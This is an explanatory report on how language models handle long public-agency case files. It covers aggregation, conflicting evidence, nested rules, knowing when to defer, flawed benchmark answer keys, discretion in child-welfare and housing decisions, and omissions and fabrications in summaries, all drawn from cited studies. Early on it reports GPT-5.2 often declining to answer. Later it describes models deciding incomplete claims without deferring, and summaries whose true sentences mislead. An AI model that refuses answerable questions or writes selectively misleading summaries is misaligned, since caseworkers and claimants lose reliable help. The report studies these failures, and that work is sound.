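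GPT-5.2 was very good at MRCR but did worse than the older GPT-5 on the message questions, mainly because it often declined to answer. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. For a caseworker, a refusal is safer than a wrong total, but almost half of the totals GPT-5.2 gave were wrong.

Models have improved at aggregation, though the evidence is older than for the other two skills. No model from before Gemini 3 Pro reached 50 at 128,000 tokens of messages. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, raised the best score to 62.4. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger in general and would probably beat that comfortably, but they still have trouble with real files. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which uses long and fragmented medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass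 rate at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra reaches 41.7% despite its near-perfect MRCR score.

Agencies can break the task of finding a total into smaller steps. Bertsch and colleagues note that a system could in principle answer the message questions by having a model label each message separately and ordinary software count the labels. Similarly, a model can extract the employer, month and amount from each payslip into a row of a table, and a spreadsheet can add up the amounts. The model then handles only a page or two at a time, so the length of the file matters much less, and a caseworker who finds seven rows for an eight-month period can see that a month is missing. This is harder when the relevant facts don't divide neatly by document. A worker's safety complaints, for example, may be spread over emails, a doctor's letter and the notes of a phone call, and each mention may make sense only in light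 of the others.

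## Conflicting facts, dates, rules and judgement

A model that has found every relevant passage in a file still has to work out what the passages establish. Two documents may give different figures. A date may refer to a different event from the one in the rule, or a payslip may belong to another member of the household. Rules can interact, so one fact determines whether another matters. Sometimes the file doesn't contain the answer, and the model should ask for more information.

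### An invented claim with two conflicts

Dana Cole applies for a rent supplement. Under the scheme's rules, which are as invented as she is, a household whose gross income in May was below $2,000 receives the difference. Another adult's earnings count if that person lived in the home on May 15. A full-time student's earnings do not count, unless the student works more than 20 hours a week. The file contains four documents:

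- On the claim form, dated June 3, Dana gives her monthly pay as $1,450 and writes that her brother Lee moved out on May 2.
- Dana's payslip for May lists gross pay of $1,780, deductions of $330 and take-home pay of $1,450.
- Lee's employer writes that he worked 24 hours a week in May and earned $1,200 gross.
- In a letter dated June 9, the landlord writes that Lee lived there until May 28, when he returned his key.

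The payslip resolves the conflict over income. Dana gave her take-home pay on the form, but the rule uses gross pay, so the right figure is $1,780. The claim also depends on the date, and nothing in the file shows which date is right.

| | Lee left on May 2 | Lee left on May 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Using Dana's gross pay | Supplement of $220 | Income of $2,980, no supplement |
| Using her take-home pay | Supplement of $550 | Income of $2,650, no supplement |

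A model's summary could easily give one date and leave out the other. The model might take the date from the landlord's letter, because the letter is more recent and the landlord has nothing to gain. The summary would then state as fact that Lee moved out on May 28, and the agency would reject the claim. But Lee may have left on May 2 and come back weeks later with the key, in which case Dana would lose $220 she is entitled to. Choosing Dana's date is just as easy to defend, since she ought to know when her brother left, but it could lead the agency to pay $220 it doesn't owe.

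A correct output would say something like this:

> Dana's gross pay for May was $1,780 (payslip). The $1,450 on the claim form is her take-home pay. The file does not establish when Lee moved out. Dana gives May 2 (claim form) and the landlord gives May 28 (letter of June 9). If Lee left by May 15, the supplement is $220. If he still lived there on that date, household income was $2,980 and the claim fails. The next step is to ask the landlord whether he has any evidence for the date besides the key, and to ask Dana for proof of Lee's new address, such as a lease.

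The output does not include a question about whether Lee is a student. He worked 24 hours a week, so the student exception can't apply to him either way.

The table also shows how one mistake can hide another. Using take-home pay overpays Dana by $330 if Lee had left, but has no effect if he was still there, because the claim then fails whichever pay figure is used. A test that checked only the outcome would then miss the error. *HoosierHelp* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test where seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.7-Max, referred simulated clients to social services. The models often found a plausible or even correct service but lost some of the client's requirements, which can affect whether the client is eligible or which documents they need.

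### Noticing that facts conflict

Models can be excellent at extracting facts from evidence but poor at noticing contradictions. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both skills on material from real environmental enforcement cases in China, such as inspection records, interview transcripts and monitoring reports. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the 14 tasks.

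| Task | GPT-5.5 | Range for the five best models |
|---|---|---|
| Extract facts from several pieces of evidence | 97.3 | 66.5–97.3 |
| Detect contradictions | 26.4 | 22.5–29.1 |
| Integrate the evidence | 23.6 | 23.6–49.5 |
| Identify the type of penalty | 88.9 | 82.8–89.4 |
| Decide the penalty | 55.9 | 50.8–67.8 |

In one contradiction task, the model had to consider where inspectors took a wastewater sample, whether the facility was operating at the time and how they carried out a rapid test. Each fact is easy to read, but affects how much the others prove. More powerful models did not reliably do better. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a mid-sized open-weight model, scored highest on integrating evidence, with twice GPT-5.5's score. Reasoning before answering didn't improve GPT-5.5's total score, which was 65.9 with reasoning and 66.3 without.

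Models do much better when they only have to compare one statement with one document. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to label each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Software then flagged any claim that some documents supported and others contradicted. This method found 90% of the conflicts in a set of 2,293 examples, and 98% of its flags were correct.

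The researchers also had three other models, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B, write short reports from conflicting web pages. Between 50% and 56% of the claims in the reports had at least one source for them and one against. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts barely changed this share. The measure is harsh because it can split "the claimant gives May 2 and the landlord gives May 28" into two claims and count both as one-sided. Liu and colleagues therefore call the result suggestive. The questions were also general ones, such as whether cats understand human emotions, and web pages on such topics are not much like case documents such as a landlord's letter.

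An agency could still borrow the method and have a model check each important fact in a draft against each document separately. Liu and colleagues warn that supplying all the documents at once is faster but often less accurate, because models tend to merge or overlook contradictory details. Separate checks require many comparisons when a file is long, such as 3,000 for 30 facts and 100 documents.

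### Dates and people

A date can be accurate but wrong for the rule being applied. *ImmigrationQA* (Shportun, 2026) trained a small model on US immigration questions. When asked when the Vietnam hostilities ended under the regulations, the model answered April 30, 1975, the day Saigon fell, but the regulations use October 15, 1978. Case files have many pairs of dates like this, such as the date on a letter and the date it arrived, or the last day someone worked and the last day the employer paid for.

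Putting events in order therefore means recording what happened on each date as well as the date. In Dana's file, "May 28, key returned" is safer than "May 28, moved out", because the landlord may have inferred the move-out from the key's return. Sorting the documents by date wouldn't help, since the landlord wrote in June about something that happened in May.

Models also attach facts to the wrong person. In a study of child-welfare notes described below, researchers removed names to protect the families. When a plan required one parent to do something, the model often accepted a note that anyone had done it. A human reader could usually use pronouns and context to tell the parents apart. Removing names caused part of this problem, but relatives who share a name, like the mother and daughter both called Maria Lopez, can cause it too.

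### Rules with exceptions to exceptions

The student rule in Dana's case has a common legal form, in which a condition applies unless an exception does, and the exception applies unless something overrides it. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules like this, including an invented law on certifying spacecraft crew and equipment. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft cases right. In ten more runs of each of the seven failed cases, the model was wrong all 70 times. Every error rejected an applicant who qualified.

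They then told the model to consider each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly approved 20 applicants, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. By April, most of the original failures had disappeared and the error rate on the spacecraft cases had fallen to 1.5%, although the model's name was the same and nobody had announced a new version. An agency that tested the model in March would have had outdated results by April, and the next unannounced change could just as well make the model worse.

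Simpson, Kozak and Doake recommend an alternative in which a model translates the rules into code and ordinary software applies them. They work for Aethis, which sells this approach. Their results still support the view that models are getting better at rules with a definite answer. Code wouldn't settle Dana's claim, though, because the result would still depend on establishing where Lee was living on May 15.

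### When the model should ask

Dana's claim fits a pattern that Afane, Ouyang and colleagues tested in *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), with help from Colorado's labour department. They wrote some unemployment claims with facts that supported a clear decision, and others that left out a fact the law requires. In one of the incomplete claims, an employer dismissed a worker for using a non-prescribed controlled substance on the job. The law set five requirements for that kind of dismissal, and the case supplied evidence for only four, so the right answer was that the claim was inconclusive.

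Four leading AI platforms received the relevant statutes and the state's guidance for adjudicators. On claims with missing information, they gave the right answer only 15% of the time on average, because they usually decided the claim anyway. More elaborate prompts made them defer more often, but they then also deferred on clear claims.

The best results came from making the model list what was missing before it decided. In this method, called SPEC, the model takes the set of requirements R from the law and guidance and the set of facts F from the claim, and works out the gap

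G = {r in R : the facts in F do not establish r}

If no facts are missing, the model decides the claim. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the missing facts. SPEC was right on 89% of claims, counting both clear and inconclusive ones.

On a checklist like this, the item has to be whether the evidence establishes where Lee lived on May 15. If the item is only "evidence of where Lee lived on May 15", Dana's file passes because it contains two conflicting statements on the subject. The test claims were also neater than most real files, because the researchers knew exactly which fact they had taken out.

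Afane and colleagues point out that procedure requires an adjudicator to defer a decision when the evidence is insufficient. A model that guesses skips the fact-finding stage, and the caseworker may not realise that facts were missing.

Clients rarely know which facts matter, so asking the right questions is a skill. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests legal consultation under Chinese law using vague, emotional accounts that leave out decisive facts. A client might claim to have been "defrauded" when what happened was not legally fraud. Models earned points by asking about the missing facts. None of the ten models did well on the benchmark as a whole, which also covered case analysis and legal drafting.

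### When the answer key contradicts itself

Tests can also penalise models for asking, because their answer keys don't always allow for an undetermined case. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases. They looked for records that gave the model identical information but had different "correct" answers.

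The audit found the most conflicting labels in PolicyGuardBench. Each of its 59,997 records pairs a policy with a summary of what a software agent did on a website, and the model must decide whether the agent broke the policy. The audit found 279 groups of identical records with opposite labels, 780 records in all. The summaries may have left out the detail that made the difference, or some labels may be wrong. Xiao and Cai do not choose between the labels because the records give no basis for doing so.

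In the version of the test set designed to avoid overlap with the training data, 60 such groups contain 143 of the 11,545 records. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of these labels. The highest accuracy it can reach is therefore

(11,545 − 61) ÷ 11,545 ≈ 99.5%

So the contradictions hardly affect the overall score. Within the 143 records, however, even a perfect reader could match only 82 labels, or 57%. The other 61 are a minimum, because the audit compared only exact copies and would have missed two records with the same missing fact but slightly different wording.

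Another benchmark, ShARC, has an example much closer to a benefit claim. The applicant lives in Minnesota, plans to study nursing and asks "Do I qualify for this benefit program?" The programme requires, among other things, that the applicant be Native American. Two records give the model the same information, but the correct response is to ask about this in one and "No" in the other. The only difference is that the second record has a hidden note saying that the applicant is not Native American. A model that asks the question loses a point on the second record, even though it was not given the note. This was one of only two such groups of records in ShARC, and neither was in the test set.

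Any benchmark that accepts only "yes" or "no" rewards guessing on undetermined cases. A model that guesses will match the label about half the time if the labels are evenly split, while a model that requests the missing fact scores zero. An agency that picks the model with the highest score may be picking the one that guesses most. A better test would include cases with facts removed, as Afane and colleagues did, and give credit for identifying the missing fact.

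Faulty scoring can distort results far more than contradictory labels do. In a set of 96 tax questions, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults and rescored the same answers, the number accepted rose from 8 to 91 for Haiku 5.5, from 9 to 87 for GPT6 Luna and from 8 to 88 for Gemma 4 31B.

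### Decisions with more than one permissible answer

Some cases have more than one acceptable answer even when all the facts are known. Xiao and Cai give an example from SOP-Bench, a benchmark of workplace procedures. Its 200 cases of suspected fake web traffic include 89 that are medium risk. The policy's default for these is to suspend the account, but an investigator may decide that a warning is enough. The answer key has 50 suspensions and 39 warnings for these cases. A model that always follows the default is marked wrong on 39 of them, even though it breaks no rule.

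The rules here leave the decision-maker a choice, which is called discretion. Two investigators could both be acting properly if one chose a warning and the other a suspension. Dana's case instead depends on a fact, whether Lee lived in the flat on May 15. That may be hard to find out, but if two caseworkers disagree about whom to believe, at least one of them is mistaken.

Studies of real casework often measure errors and differences in discretion together. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child-welfare agency that was concerned that it stayed involved with some families for too long. Each family usually has a service plan with activities such as learning to manage anger, and caseworkers record every meeting, call and email in notes. The researchers obtained 52,748 notes on 720 families who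 received services between January 2022 and June 2025. To keep the notes private, they ran Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on local computers.

For 100 of the families, the model summarised each note and then decided whether it showed work or progress on an activity in the plan. A researcher labelled the same 6,031 notes by hand. The study reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

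κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the shortest cases, the model and the researcher agreed on 80.4% of notes. They would be expected to agree on about 50% by chance, so kappa was about 0.6.

| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
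|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model was most useful on short cases, where the family and the caseworker mostly followed the plan. The agency most wanted to understand the longer cases, which tended to depart from the plan. For example, a parent might be placed under house arrest, making a planned activity with the child impossible. Caseworkers then dealt with the new problem, and the model often counted their notes as progress on the old plan.

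The model did help show how cases changed. The researchers had it label each note by theme, such as health or custody, and combined the results with their own labels for relevance. In the longest cases, notes about problems outside the plan became more common over time. An agency could treat such a trend as a reason to review the plan.

Some of the notes the model got wrong had clear right answers. It did not recognise a hospital's acronym, for instance, or know that "Form 1" had to do with mental health care. Other notes were hard for people too. One plan called for the agency to get two separated parents to work with a family mediator. Instead, the caseworker reluctantly became the go-between and arranged the children's visits. Agency staff on the research team said management might not count this as progress on the plan, because mediating is not a caseworker's job. But caseworkers often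 help in ways outside their official duties to build trust, so it could also count as progress. Only one researcher labelled the notes, consulting agency staff on the ambiguous ones, so the kappa scores don't show how often two caseworkers would have agreed.

### Who gets housing first

Discretion matters even more when resources are scarce. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked models to rank homeless households in St. Louis by need, using questionnaires from 2021 to 2024. The households were 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. For privacy, the researchers again used small local models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Each model compared about 40% of the possible pairs of households, and an algorithm turned the results into a full ranking.

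The researchers ran each model twice and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. The correlation between two runs of the same model was only 0.03 to 0.48. Some of the difference may come from which pairs each run included, but a household's place in the queue clearly depended heavily on chance. Whatever view one takes of discretion, this is an error, because nothing about the households had changed between the runs.

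The city already scores households with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT. Correlations between the models' rankings and those scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22, and Llama's were negative for all three groups. The researchers then checked whether the rankings predicted who received intensive housing help, using AUC, the probability that a ranking places a randomly chosen recipient above a randomly chosen non-recipient. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.62. The VI-SPDAT scored 0.69 for single adults but only 0.53 for families and 0.51 for young people.

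The existing score was also a poor guide to caseworkers' decisions. Those decisions are an imperfect standard, because whether a household gets housing depends partly on what is vacant that week. The models' low scores don't prove that they chose the wrong households, but they give an agency no reason to trust those choices.

Larger models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were tested only on a simpler task, choosing which household in each of ten pairs would get long-term housing support. Given only predictions of whether each household would become homeless again, seven of the eight models favoured the household at lower risk, while GPT-3.5 almost always favoured the one at higher risk. Either choice can be defended, because favouring lower risk aims for the best results from scarce housing and favouring higher risk helps those in most danger. US homelessness services have chosen to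 give priority to those at higher risk, so an agency that installed one of the seven models could reverse its own policy without noticing.

### What better models could change

All of these models are older than the leading models of late 2026, and those in the two casework studies are also very small. Better models will probably remove many of the errors on questions that have a right answer. The failures on nested exceptions mostly disappeared within a month, and a newer model is less likely to misread a hospital acronym or rank the same households differently between runs. But stronger models had no clear advantage at finding contradictions in the enforcement test, which is the main evidence that the improvement may not come from better models alone. Results with methods such as SPEC suggest that agencies can get some of it by changing how they set the task.

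The case for leaving discretion to people rests on competence and authority. On competence, Moon and colleagues argue that child-welfare decisions depend on context, training and discussion with coworkers, which a model reading notes can't reproduce. This argument could weaken as models improve and receive more of the context. On authority, Pokharel and colleagues stress that rules about who gets scarce help come out of a social and political process. A more capable model might apply such a rule more faithfully, but that wouldn't give it the right to choose the rule.

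Human discretion can be arbitrary. Two families with the same needs may get different help because they have different caseworkers, and a model that treated them alike would arguably be fairer. That is a good reason to use models to look for unexplained differences between similar cases, but a weaker reason to let them decide, because a model can consistently follow a priority that nobody chose, as the housing test showed.

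Even if people keep the discretionary decisions, a model has to recognise which decisions are discretionary, and that question often has a right answer. Shportun's immigration model failed to recognise a discretionary decision when asked what an officer should do once a waiver applicant had shown extreme hardship. It answered that the officer should approve the application, but the officer must then weigh all the circumstances and may still refuse.

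One of Afane and colleagues' examples shows how a model and an adjudicator could divide the work. A claimant quit after her employer cut her pay from $35 to $25 an hour, when the local rate for the job was $32 to $38. She may qualify if the cut was unreasonable and she objected to it. A model can report the local rate, flag that the file doesn't show whether she objected, and list as an open question whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only hers. The adjudicator then decides whether the cut was unreasonable.

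## What summaries leave out and what they invent

Caseworkers often ask a model to summarise a case, which requires deciding which facts to keep. Legal experts who summarise US civil rights lawsuits use about 1,300 words for a case of some 512,000 tokens, so they leave out nearly everything in the file. A summary is useful only if it keeps the facts the decision depends on.

A length limit forces a summary to leave things out, and the model's training partly determines which things. The model has learned from other text what summaries usually mention, such as names, dates and outcomes, so a fact that matters in one case out of fifty can be treated as a minor detail. The instructions also affect what is left out, and they may not match the legal test. A caseworker who asks for a summary of the medical evidence will probably get diagnoses and treatments, when the legal question is whether the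 claimant could still do her old job. Sometimes the decision depends on something that didn't happen, such as a warning the employer never gave, and a summary usually won't list what is missing from the file unless someone asks.

### How true sentences can mislead

Suppose that the claimant who quit over the unsafe night shift has a file that establishes these facts:

- She worked nights at a warehouse for three years.
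- Her employer warned her twice about lateness in the final year.
- In February she wrote to her manager twice to say that one person was running the loading bay alone at night. The manager replied that staffing would not change.
- On March 14 she left in the middle of a shift and did not return.

The agency's software asks for a summary of no more than 50 words, and the model writes:

> The claimant worked night shifts at a warehouse for three years. She received two warnings for lateness in her final year. On March 14, she left mid-shift and did not return. The employer considers her to have resigned.

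Every sentence is true, so precision is 100%, but most readers would conclude that an unreliable worker had walked out. The legal question is whether she had good cause to leave, and the best evidence is in the two letters and the manager's reply. Mentioning the warnings just before the departure also suggests a connection that isn't in any document. If the second sentence instead said that she had complained twice about unsafe staffing and that her manager had refused to change it, the summary would be about the same length but would suggest that she had good cause.

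A summary can change a finding by leaving out a few words. If a doctor wrote that a claimant could return to work on light duties, a summary saying only that she could return to work omits the restriction and also invents a finding, because the doctor never said the claimant was fit for her normal job. Summaries of asylum interviews carry the same risks, and a caseworker who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice what is missing.

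### A hundred lawsuits and a 26-item checklist

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared models' summaries of 100 US court cases with summaries by legal experts. The cases come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website whose experts spend one to four hours on each summary. Plaintiffs filed 83 of the cases in 2025, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. The sample had 20 cases at each of five lengths, from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens.

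The 12 models, all from 2025, received the documents and definitions of 26 items that a summary should cover where they apply. The items include the filing date, the parties, what each side wants, the court's rulings, any appeals, the terms of a settlement and the facts behind the claims. These definitions covered what the test would check, so the models had more help than a request to "summarise this case" would give them.

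To score a summary, another model lists the information it gives for each item, does the same for the expert's summary and compares the two lists. Suppose that the expert names three remedies the plaintiffs want: an injunction, damages and legal fees. The model's summary names an injunction and a formal declaration of their rights. One remedy matches, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3. Dou and colleagues pool the matches across all the items and combine precision and recall into a single score, F1:

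F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.4. For an item with only one possible value, such as the filing date, a partial match earns half credit.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1, 59.1 out of 100, with a precision of 66.6 and a recall of 55.3. The table compares it with four of the other models. The experts' summaries averaged 885 words.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Average words |
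|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6 | 55.3 | 476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.4 | 59.3 | 559 |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 943 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 712 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 69.3 | 40.4 | 293 |

For ten of the 12 models, precision exceeded recall by about ten points or more. Dou and colleagues conclude that models leave out important information more often than they make things up. The two exceptions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, covered more of what the experts included but also added more that the experts had not included. Qwen3 wrote the shortest summaries of the five and had the highest precision and the lowest recall.

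The scoring compares Gemini's summary with the expert's summary, not with the court documents, so a true fact that the expert left out counts as an error. In the example above, the plaintiffs may well have asked for a declaration. A precision of 66.6 therefore doesn't mean that a third of what Gemini wrote was false. Fabrication was probably much rarer than the precision figures suggest, so the imbalance between omission and fabrication is probably larger than the ten-point gap.

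The automatic scoring is also imprecise. When Dou and colleagues checked it against human judgements, the best scoring model agreed with people on only 74% of comparisons between single values, so small differences between models' scores may mean little.

### Longer cases and rarer facts

Recall fell as cases got longer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision rose slightly, from 63.4 on the shortest cases to 68.1 on the longest.

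| Length of case (tokens) | Gemini's recall | Words in Gemini's summary | Words in expert's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 63.6 | 405 | 470 |
| 64,000 | 58.4 | 426 | 745 |
| 128,000 | 57.6 | 475 | 745 |
| 256,000 | 49.4 | 515 | 1,126 |
| 512,000 | 47.9 | 560 | 1,339 |

The experts wrote nearly three times as much about the longest cases as about the shortest, but Gemini wrote only 38% more. Part of the loss may therefore come from the length of the summaries rather than how well the model processes the file. Prompting for longer summaries of longer files might recover some of it, although GPT-5 wrote 840 words on the longest cases and still had a recall of only 50.7.

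Some models had context windows too small for the longest cases. Claude Sonnet 4 had a limit of 200,000 tokens, so the researchers cut text from the end of each document until the case fitted. Its recall on these cases (41.9) was still slightly higher than that of GPT-4.1 (39.8), which could fit them in full.

The averages don't show how much scores varied between items. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries scored 0.97 for the filing date and 0.80 for the judge's name, but only 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on three items about settlements. The five leading models all scored below 0.2 on settlements, court-ordered monitoring and related cases. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so the exact settlement scores are uncertain, but scoring noise can't explain a gap this wide.

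Dou and colleagues point out that facts like these appear less often in the documents and usually near the end, while the parties' names recur throughout. Similarly, in many benefit files the claimant's name is on every page, but the letter that changes the outcome may be a single sheet. A model can score well on average by reliably reporting facts the caseworker could find on the cover sheet.

### Collecting the facts before writing

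The researchers also tried filling in the checklist without writing a summary. They cut each case into pieces of 16,000 tokens and had small open-weight models read them in date order, building up the answer to one checklist item at a time. Recall was on average 28.2 points, or 60%, higher than in the summaries by the five leading commercial models. The gain was 45.9 points for related cases and 36.6 for settlements, but only 13.9 for basic facts such as the filing date.

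The comparison favours the checklist, because a list has no length limit and a summary does. But it still shows that even small models could find much of the missing information when required to look for it.

The method also produced many wrong entries. Models tended to keep a mistake on the list as they read the remaining pieces, and they filled in items that should have stayed empty. The method's best F1 was 38.8, compared with 46.9 when GPT-4.1 read the whole case and answered a separate question for each item. Some of the extra entries may have been true but missing from the experts' summaries, which were again the source of the answer key. If each entry cites its source, a caseworker can delete a wrong entry more easily than notice a missing one, so an agency might accept the lower precision.

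### What earlier models invented, and where

Two studies of older models looked more closely at the statements that don't match the answer key. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to list what a set of two to ten documents said about a topic. Depending on the model, up to 45% of the points about news articles and up to 75% of those about conversations matched nothing in the answer key. The study counts all of these as hallucinated.

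The researchers then read more than 700 points by hand and published a breakdown of the errors for news articles. Most of the erroneous points were repetitive, off topic or too general to be useful. Between 0% and 9% of the errors, depending on the model and the instructions, were outright fabrications. Another 9% to 37% distorted something real, for example by presenting one person's opinion as a general view. The light-duties example belongs in this group. A published hallucination rate can therefore be many times the rate at which a model invents facts, so anyone comparing products needs to know what the supplier counted.

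Models made things up more often when the documents contained nothing on the topic. Although they were instructed to reply "No insights found" in such cases, GPT-4o still wrote a summary about 44% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 79%. A fixed template creates the same situation whenever it has a heading, such as "Previous employment" or "Criminal record", for which the file has no information. Every model also got worse as the number of documents increased.

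Errors also became more common towards the end of the list. The first three points were an exception, because models often opened with a general remark that Belem and colleagues counted as an error.

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found a similar decline in continuous prose. They tested GPT-4o mini and three small open-weight models on documents of up to 8,000 tokens. They split each summary into single facts, had another model score each fact from 0 to 1 for how well the source supported it, and averaged the scores for each fifth of the summary. In Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of the longest Wikipedia articles, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Summaries written by people did not show this pattern, and in a set of news articles their scores dipped in the middle and then recovered.

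Attention may partly explain the drop in support. A model writing the fortieth sentence of a summary divides its attention between the source and the 39 sentences it has already written. Llama's attention to its own text was much higher for the last sentence than for the first or middle one. Mistral 7B, which showed no consistent drop in support, gave its own text about the same attention throughout. This is only a correlation in two small models. A model that relies on its own earlier sentences could build on an early mistake, or continue in a plausible direction that the source doesn't support.

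Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by having Llama summarise each part of the document separately and then merge the results. For articles of 7,000 tokens, this raised support in the last fifth of the summary from 0.64 to 0.75. Both studies used models that are now old, so they are not evidence that the newest models still get worse towards the end. An agency can easily test for the problem by checking the last paragraphs of its own summaries as carefully as the first.

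### Medical claims in November 2026

Current evidence comes from MLCR-AA, the medical-records test mentioned earlier, which scores false statements and missing ones separately. Wisedocs, a company that works on medical claims, wrote the questions, and Artificial Analysis, which independently compares AI models, runs the test. According to Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work*, the test uses ten invented but realistic claims, each 25,000 to 64,000 tokens long and consisting of 50 to 150 summaries of visits to different medical specialists.

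The easiest questions in the full set ask for a single fact, such as the date of the injury. The published results use 60 unpublished questions from the hardest levels, each asked three times. A typical question at this level is why the claimant has not been able to return to work, and another is what a series of contradictory recommendations about surgery shows about how the doctors made their decisions. No single page has the answer, so the model must follow the case across many visits and cite evidence for its account. Answering these questions requires the same selection of facts as writing a general summary.

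Under the rules that Artificial Analysis now uses, three models from different companies judge each answer: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7. Their votes determine three results:

- An answer is complete if at least two judges find that it covers every part of the question, agrees with the expected conclusion and mentions any gap in the records on which that conclusion depends.
- It is accurate if at least two judges find no claim that contradicts the records.
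- It passes if at least two judges each find it both complete and accurate.

According to Artificial Analysis, a different model led on each measure in late November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate (43.9%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 the highest completeness (64.8%), and GPT-6.2 Sol the highest accuracy (98.9%). So the most accurate model contradicted the records in about two of its 180 answers, while even the most complete one left out something important in more than a third of its answers.

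No model was strong on both completeness and accuracy. GPT-6.2 Sol was not among the top three on pass rate, so it passed at most 41.7% of the time. Because it made so few contradictions, it must have failed mostly by leaving something out. Sonnet 5.5 passed 41.7% of the time, 23 points below its completeness score. Most of that gap probably comes from answers that covered everything but got some detail wrong, since an answer that includes more has more details to get wrong. An answer can also fail if one pair of judges finds it complete and a different pair finds it accurate.

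### How the judges learned to tell wrong from missing

Separating false statements from missing ones depends on the judges, and it took Wisedocs two attempts. According to its *MLCR v1.1* (August 2026), the first version's accuracy rules listed missing details alongside altered dates and names, so an answer could count as inaccurate just for leaving something out.

The judges also applied the rules differently. A Claude judge tended to accept an answer if the overall story was right, even when a visit number or date was wrong. A GPT judge checked answers more strictly, point by point, and penalised small omissions. A Gemini judge fell in between. On accuracy, the Claude and GPT judges agreed on only 12.9% of a sample of answers.

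Wisedocs rewrote the instructions so that judges had to cite a false claim when they called an answer inaccurate. Judges decided what was true from the medical records, so an answer no longer lost marks for true facts missing from the human reference answer. This fixes the weakness in GAVEL's precision figures. Judges also had to check each date, visit and attribution separately. To count as complete, an answer had to mention important absences, such as that no document recorded a refusal of surgery.

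After these changes, the Claude and GPT judges agreed 62.3% of the time on accuracy, and agreement between the Gemini and GPT judges rose from 12.5% to 47.9%. Despite this large improvement, the judges still often disagree, so a model's score depends partly on which model judges it. The judges and the rules for completeness have changed since then. The best pass rate in August was 64.4%, for Claude Fable 5, and the lower figure for November doesn't mean that models have become worse.

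Real claim files would probably be harder. The test starts from tidy summaries of each visit, so someone has already done part of the selecting, and the input contains no faint scans or handwritten notes. The accuracy score may also miss some fabrications, because an invented detail can be absent from the records without contradicting them.

### Omissions and fabrications in legal work

A test of legal work also covers those unsupported claims. Harvey, a legal AI company, supplied 120 tasks in which a model reads a set of documents and writes something a lawyer might need, such as a memo or a summary of a witness's testimony. A typical task has 55 criteria. Another model lists statements that contradict the documents, cite something the documents don't contain or have no basis in them. A second check of each listed statement then removes false alarms. A fabrication is "material" if it would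 mislead a reader on a point of substance.

The table shows results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. A task counts as fully passed only if it meets every criterion and has no material fabrication.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks fully passed | Material fabrications per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
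| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.8% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

Astra for Law, a legal version of OpenAI's model, produced about one material fabrication in every 33 tasks. It also missed about three of the 55 criteria in a typical task, so it fully passed only a fifth of tasks. If its misses were spread evenly, it would have fully passed only about 4% (0.944⁵⁵), so the misses must be concentrated in the harder tasks. A missed criterion isn't always an omission, since an answer can discuss the right point but analyse it badly.

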